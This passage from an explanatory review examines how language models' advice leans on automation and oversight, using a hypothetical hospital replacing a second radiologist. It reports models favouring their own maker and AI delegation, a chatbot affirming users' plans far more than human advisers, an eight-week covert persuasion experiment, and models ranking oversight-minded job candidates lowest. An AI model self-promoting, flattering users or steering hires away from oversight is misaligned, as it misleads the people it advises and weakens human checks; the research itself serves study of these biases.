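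The researchers also asked Claude Code to appoint an AI judge for tasks such as certifying an election. It appointed Claude 92% of the time even when the prompt recommended a competitor, but 7% of the time without its built-in instructions. Anyone testing a model for bias should therefore test both the bare model and the product people use, since the two can give opposite results.

Audits without such a tool find smaller or less consistent effects. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, compared how models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ranked AI products with how those products performed on benchmarks. On average, the models ranked their own company's products 0.2 places too high, equivalent to moving them up one place in one list out of five. OpenAI's models did this the most.

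In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, while other companies' models recommended it in 15%. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did, so models' preference for their maker's products seems to be specific to questions about AI assistants.

In *LLMs Play Favorites*, Pinkowish gave four models identical proposals from four AI companies, changing only the company names. Telling a model which company had built it changed which company it recommended. Yet both OpenAI models tested strongly favoured OpenAI even when the prompt didn't identify their maker, so some of the preference must come from training. The order of the proposals also mattered, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 choosing the first or last one 70% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance.

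### Asking for "the best" and "right now"

Trabelsi and colleagues' prompts all asked for the best current options. Such questions read like headlines from trend articles, and a model that continues them in the same style will probably mention AI. The researchers acknowledge the problem and cite *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?*, an anonymous 2026 paper under review, which found that superlatives and phrases like "right now" make models recommend AI more often. They don't say how large this effect is, so some or most of AI's 75% share could remain under neutral wording.

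The experiments on brands show how large such effects can be. *How Language Models Learn Taste* asked 102 models about 42 product categories in four ways:

| Request | Categories where the most common answer changed | Answers matching the brand the model usually names |
|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | – | 89% |
| Choose a brand | 6 of 42 | 73% |
| Recommend a brand | 16 of 42 | 57% |
| Recommend some, then pick one | 26 of 42 | 31% |

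The models had the same information each time, but their answers moved further from their usual brand as the question called for more judgement. In the last version, a model's usual brand still appeared in 83% of its recommendation lists but was the final pick only 31% of the time. A test that counts whether AI appears in a list could therefore give a very different impression from one that requires a single choice.

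If removing "best" and "right now", separately and together, hardly changed AI's share, wording would not be an important cause.

The wording of the questions can't be the whole explanation. The salary and graduate experiments required a number as the answer and used the same wording for AI and other subjects, but the models still overestimated more for AI. Wording may well explain why AI is so prominent in lists, but it is unlikely to explain why models overvalue it.

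### Whether text written by models reinforces the lean

Trabelsi and colleagues also suggest a feedback loop, in which models write favourably about AI, the text ends up online, and later models learn from it. This remains a hypothesis. El-Yabroudi and colleagues' paper illustrates how such text could reach later models, since chatbots' verdicts on human drivers are now part of the published literature on crashes, but it doesn't show that any model has learned from them.

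Simple arithmetic gives an idea of when such a loop would matter. Suppose a share *h* of human writing on a topic favours AI. Each new model favours AI by *b* more than the text it learned from, and models write a share *m* of the text for the next generation. The favourable share of the text then settles at

*s* = *h* + *mb* / (1 − *m*).

With *h* at 50% and *b* at 10 percentage points, the share would settle at about 54% if models wrote 30% of the text, and at about 73% if they wrote 70%. If *b* were zero, the loop would change nothing, so it can enlarge a lean but not create one. These figures also assume that human writers don't pick up views from machine-written text and that developers don't filter it out.

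Some experiments support parts of this mechanism. Cloud and colleagues (2025), cited in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, found that a model can acquire another model's traits by training on that model's output. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), cited by Trabelsi and colleagues, found that models trained repeatedly on generated text lose variety, which is known as model collapse. This loss would tend to strengthen whichever view was already dominant. That view might be enthusiasm about AI in career advice, but it could just as well be blame for the machine in a story about a lone self-driving car.

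## What the findings mean for advice on automation and oversight

In a hypothetical hospital, two radiologists separately read every scan. The manager asks a language model whether software should replace the second reader, and the hospital makes the change. A year later, the remaining radiologist and the software both miss a tumour, and the manager asks the model why. A bias for or against automation could affect the model's answers at several points, with different consequences.

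| What the manager asks | How the answer could lean | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| How should we spend next year's budget? | AI comes first whatever the alternatives | The hospital never prices a cheaper option, such as longer reading times |
| Should software replace the second reader? | The model overrates the software or the specialist | A radiologist loses a useful job, or the hospital turns down a better system |
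| Which evaluation of the software is more convincing? | The model prefers the one a chatbot wrote | Weaker evidence could decide the purchase |
| Why did we miss this scan? | The model blames only the radiologist or only the software | The hospital disciplines someone unfairly, or fixes the wrong thing |

A wrong answer to the last question can leave the cause in place. Disciplining the radiologist won't protect the next patient if the software can't recognise a certain kind of tumour, and replacing the software may not help if the radiologist had too little time for each scan. Nobody seems to have tested whether models tend to blame the person or the machine when both fail, so the manager has no known bias to correct for.

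### Direct tests of advice on automation

Very few studies have asked models anything like the manager's first question about the second reader, and none of those were about medicine. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, describes the closest one. A team led by Esade Business School in Barcelona gave seven models, including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, pairs of business strategies to choose between. One choice was whether a firm should use technology to automate workers' jobs or to augment them, which means helping people do those jobs.

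The models leaned towards augmentation, which is evidence against a simple preference for replacing people. They also tended to give the same advice whatever the company's circumstances. The researchers think models pick up the favourable associations of words like "augmentation" from their training text. However, both automation and augmentation involve using technology, so the choice between them can't show whether a model would ever advise a firm to leave a job as it is.

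Guey and colleagues tested hiring statements in which one side had no AI, and all ten models favoured the side with AI. The two results are compatible if models favour a person working with AI over either one alone. That preference would not give the hospital a clear answer, because the software would augment the first reader and automate the second reader's job. The advice could therefore depend on whether the manager describes the plan as augmentation or automation.

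The answer could also depend on which option the manager asks about. Guey and colleagues scored answers from −2 to +2, with positive scores favouring AI. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.07, close to neutral, when asked whether AI-assisted hiring was better at finding top candidates, but 1.00, a clear rejection, when asked whether human-only hiring was better. A manager who asked only whether a second radiologist was better than software might get an answer that favours the software more strongly than if they had asked whether the software was better.

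Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, tested how simulated company boards make decisions about delegation. GPT-4o played all the board members, who voted on 154 invented proposals. Some proposals would hand executive decisions to AI agents, and others were ordinary operational changes. Each flawed proposal contained one fatal error that a reader could find in the text, such as a breach of regulations or figures that didn't add up. The researchers gave each board a different attitude to AI.

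| Board's attitude to AI | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved | Extra approval for AI delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 97.5% | 86.5% | 15.8 points |
| Pragmatic user | 100% | 77.0% | 17.1 points |
| No mention of AI | 97.5% | 51.4% | 0.6 points |
| Sceptical | 97.5% | 14.9% | −5.4 points |

The board with no stated attitude is probably most like a model that a manager consults without special instructions. It showed almost no general preference for delegating to AI, though it approved flawed proposals 8.1 points more often when they involved delegation. The sceptical board was far better at rejecting flawed proposals and approved just as many sound ones. This is unsurprising because its instructions emphasised verification, but it suggests that asking a model to check a plan sceptically can help. Real plans rarely have a single planted error, so the benefit could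 be smaller in practice.

### Which jobs models think AI can do

The manager might instead ask how much of a radiologist's work AI could do. Researchers have asked models this kind of question on a large scale. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) introduced the method that became standard, which counts a task as "exposed" if AI could halve the time it takes without reducing quality. Exposure is different from replacement, since a radiologist who reads scans twice as fast still has a job unless the hospital decides to cut it.

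In that study, GPT-4 and human raters agreed on 80.8% of their judgements about whether AI could speed up the work directly, without extra software, but the correlation between their ratings was only 0.223. Both figures are possible when few tasks count as exposed. For example, if people mark 14 of 100 tasks as exposed and a model marks 15, but only five tasks are on both lists, they agree on 81 tasks (the five and the 76 that neither marked), while the correlation is only 0.23. High agreement therefore doesn't show that a model can pick out the same exposed tasks as people. A low correlation doesn't show that the model favours automation either, because the human raters could be wrong and the errors could go in either direction.

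Newer models also give different exposure scores. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three of them the same tasks and found that their average scores differed by a factor of 3.6. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) gives the range as 0.14 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower.

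Models agree better on which jobs are more exposed than on how exposed they are. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine models rate tasks in British jobs. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% with one model to 38% with another, but the correlations between the models' rankings were 0.74 to 0.92. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* found even closer agreement using a different method, which rates whether AI could learn a task through reinforcement learning. Its main model's scores had a correlation of about 0.97 with those of two other models. (Correlation ignores differences in level, so one model could still rate every job higher than another.)

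Even with perfect agreement, the score would depend on a hidden judgement about how much credit to give a task that AI could speed up only with additional software or the ability to interpret images. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) examines this judgement. Under the standard method, a directly exposed task scores 1, an unexposed task scores 0, and an in-between task scores δ, usually set at ½. A job's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time each task takes.

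Reading scans is an in-between task. Suppose that a radiologist spends 60% of the week on it, 15% on drafting letters that a chatbot could speed up directly, and 25% on procedures and conversations that AI can't shorten. The job's exposure is then

0.15 + 0.60δ.

This gives 15% if δ is 0, 45% if it is ½ and 75% if it is 1. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can determine the right value of δ, because that depends on how much unrealised potential should count today. A manager who asked for a percentage would see only the result of choosing a value for δ. The hospital would learn more from the track record of the software it plans to buy.

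### Whether a tilted answer would move anyone

A biased answer can do harm only if someone acts on it. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, about 420 people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Participants rated the chatbot above human advisers, but its advice had no clear effect on how much they gave. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences were not statistically significant.

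One reason may be that the two kinds of adviser suggested almost the same amounts, averaging £36.70 for the chatbot and £35.90 for people. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly how it would split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. Its strong preference largely disappeared when it advised someone. A model's preference for software might likewise be weaker in a real conversation than when researchers question the model in isolation.

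The same flexibility could make matters worse if the manager already wants to cut a post. The chatbot affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The manager might then end up with the same preference and better arguments for it.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in everyday use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks to get used to it, some participants spent eight weeks with a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. Others had an ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

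Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a specific payment by about 1 percentage point, which is not distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure of attitudes, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the covert argument and 0.36 for the open conversation.

Covert persuasion failed largely because it rarely happened. Even after the researchers added prompts about the economy, 40% of participants in that group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, the effect on them would be 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations. That is less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so brief mentions also seem to persuade less than a full discussion.

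The hospital manager raises the subject and asks for a recommendation, so the model has an opportunity to influence the decision. But the chatbot in the open conversation had instructions to change people's minds, which an ordinary model doesn't have. A smaller experiment in the same study is a better comparison. Paid participants discussed social media with a chatbot that either gave a balanced view or presented social media more positively. The positive version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A lean from training might be subtler than one from an instruction, so its effect could be even smaller.

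None of these results shows whether a manager would cut a job. Recommendations about a specific case may influence people more than arguments about policy. Guey and colleagues cite research by Wilson and Caliskan in which people making hiring decisions followed a biased AI's preferences up to 90% of the time.

Small effects can also add up, as Maier and colleagues note. If 1,000 hospitals face the same decision and a slight tilt towards automation in a model's advice raises the chance of replacing the second reader from 50% to 51%, ten more hospitals will replace theirs on average. No manager could detect the tilt from their own conversation.

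Relying on one model for advice creates a further risk, even if the model has no tilt. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each hire a different consultant, and each consultant independently has a 5% chance of overlooking a serious weakness in the software. About 50 hospitals will get bad advice, and the other 950 can warn them. If all 1,000 hospitals instead ask one model that has the same 5% chance of overlooking the weakness, the expected number of hospitals getting bad advice is still 50. However, there is a 95% chance that none of them get bad advice and a 5% chance that they all do, in which case no hospital can warn the others. Using models from different developers would reduce this risk only partly, because they often make the same mistakes.

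### When a person keeps the final say

A model that favours augmentation may suggest a compromise in which the software acts as the second reader and the radiologist makes the final decision. This protects patients only if the radiologist has the time, information and authority to disagree with the software.

If the hospital saves money by raising the radiologist's load from 60 to 120 scans in a six-hour shift, the time for each scan falls from six minutes to three. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes earlier research on aviation, medicine and the military that found people are especially likely to skip their own checks of automated advice when under mental strain. The radiologist also needs to know which kinds of scan the software handles badly. Even then, spotting a mistake achieves little if the radiologist can't override the software or order another scan.

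Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, examined how the available choices affect an overseer. They had 274 people watch videos from a simulated delivery drone as it met ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible responses, and participants could choose from six, four, two or one, depending on how many an AI system blocked as unsafe. In the last emergency, every response led to a crash.

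Participants with only one available response felt less responsible for the crash than the others did. They also felt that they knew less and had less influence over what happened, but they did not rate the developer as more responsible. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between participants with two, four and six options. This suggests that designers can remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible, as long as a real choice remains.

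The single-option group also made the best decisions, because the AI always left the correct response available in the first nine emergencies. Limiting people to two or four options didn't significantly improve their decisions. The overseers were therefore most accurate when they contributed nothing, but this arrangement would also have left them unable to correct an AI that chose wrongly. They could reject every option, but they did so in under 2% of decisions, probably because inaction couldn't solve the problem. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice.

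The participants were not trained overseers and nothing real was at stake, so a radiologist might feel and act differently. Other people may also see the overseer's responsibility differently from how the overseer does. In the hospital experiments described earlier, participants held a nurse about equally responsible whether the nurse had to approve each decision or could only step in when necessary. A radiologist with little real choice could therefore feel barely responsible and still take most of the blame, as in a moral crumple zone.

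The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most software for reading scans. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations using the systems to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing each case. Faas and colleagues support the view that oversight based on pseudo-choices should not satisfy the Act.

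As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 August 2028, so a hospital should confirm the date before planning around it.

Oversight also depends on who gets the job, and a hospital might use a model to shortlist applicants. Mao and colleagues rewrote only the introductions of 566 real résumés so that the same candidate trusted AI, used it pragmatically, didn't mention it, or stressed verification and human oversight. All seven models preferred every other version to the one that stressed oversight. Assuming no ties, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have picked the candidate who didn't mention AI over the one who stressed oversight about 81% of the time. Real differences in qualifications had a larger effect, but among similarly qualified candidates this preference could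 filter out the people most inclined to check the software.

Developers' published rules offer the manager only limited help. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's models should take an objective point of view by default and should not steer users towards an agenda. Its rules on human control mainly cover the models' own behaviour. For example, models must not try to evade shutdown. A model could follow all of these rules and still advise the hospital to drop its second reader. Whether that advice is good depends on the evidence about the software, which the manager has to check.

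### Checks a manager can run

The most useful thing to give a model is a track record, since the newer models that Bo and colleagues tested usually backed the better predictor when they could see one. It has to be the right record, though. A second reader is there to catch what the first reader misses, and overall accuracy doesn't measure that. Here are invented results for 1,000 scans that contain tumours, of which the first radiologist finds 850:

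| Second reader | Tumours found alone | Found among the first reader's 150 misses | Found by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 850 | 60 | 910 |
| Software | 880 | 45 | 895 |

The software is better alone but worse as a second reader, because it tends to miss the same tumours as the first radiologist. If a model were given only the first column, the evidence would support recommending the wrong option. Even the full table leaves out false alarms, the difference of 15 tumours could be due to chance, and results from another hospital might not apply if its patients or scanners differ.

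The manager can also repeat the question with the radiologist's and the software's records swapped. If the model still recommends the software, the name may be influencing it more than the record. Each version needs several runs, with the options in both orders. The test can't account for real differences between the two, such as a radiologist's ability to phone the doctor who ordered the scan.

Hiding the identities by calling the options A and B is likely to work better than telling the model to ignore them. Mao and colleagues told GPT-4o to disregard candidates' attitudes to AI unless they showed relevant competence. On a scale where 100 means always choosing the candidate who never mentioned AI over the one who stressed oversight, its score then rose from 12.9 to 81.6.

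After the missed scan, the manager should ask the model how to prevent another one as well as who was at fault, because a question about fault tends to produce a single name. The answer might include retraining the software on similar scans or bringing back a second radiologist for difficult cases. But models can produce long lists of sensible measures for almost any accident, so the manager still has to check the software's logs and the radiologist's workload that day to find out which measures would have changed the outcome.

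The question should name everyone who could have affected the result, including the software's developer, the staff who installed it and whoever set the threshold for an alert. It should also name the manager, who removed the second reader and has an obvious reason to leave that out. A model can't take account of a decision missing from the question. But naming someone may suggest that they share the fault, and a model that divides blame evenly among everyone named may not have weighed their roles.

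Before buying the software, the manager should ask the chatbot for the strongest case against it. This counters a chatbot's tendency to affirm the user's plan, and it resembles the scepticism that helped Mao and colleagues' simulated boards reject flawed proposals. A model can argue fluently for almost any position on request, so a persuasive case is not evidence that the plan is bad. The case is useful when it makes specific claims that the hospital can check, for example that the software performs worse on images from older scanners.

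Asking a second model can reveal errors that are peculiar to the first, but not errors that both share. Henseke and colleagues describe a model's rating as the sum of four parts:

rating = truth + shared error + that model's own error + random variation.

Asking the same model repeatedly averages out random variation in its answers, and asking several models reduces the effect of each one's own error. But an error that the models share remains however many of them a hospital manager asks. To detect it, the hospital needs evidence from outside the models, such as a trial in which the software and the second radiologist read the same scans before anyone loses a job.
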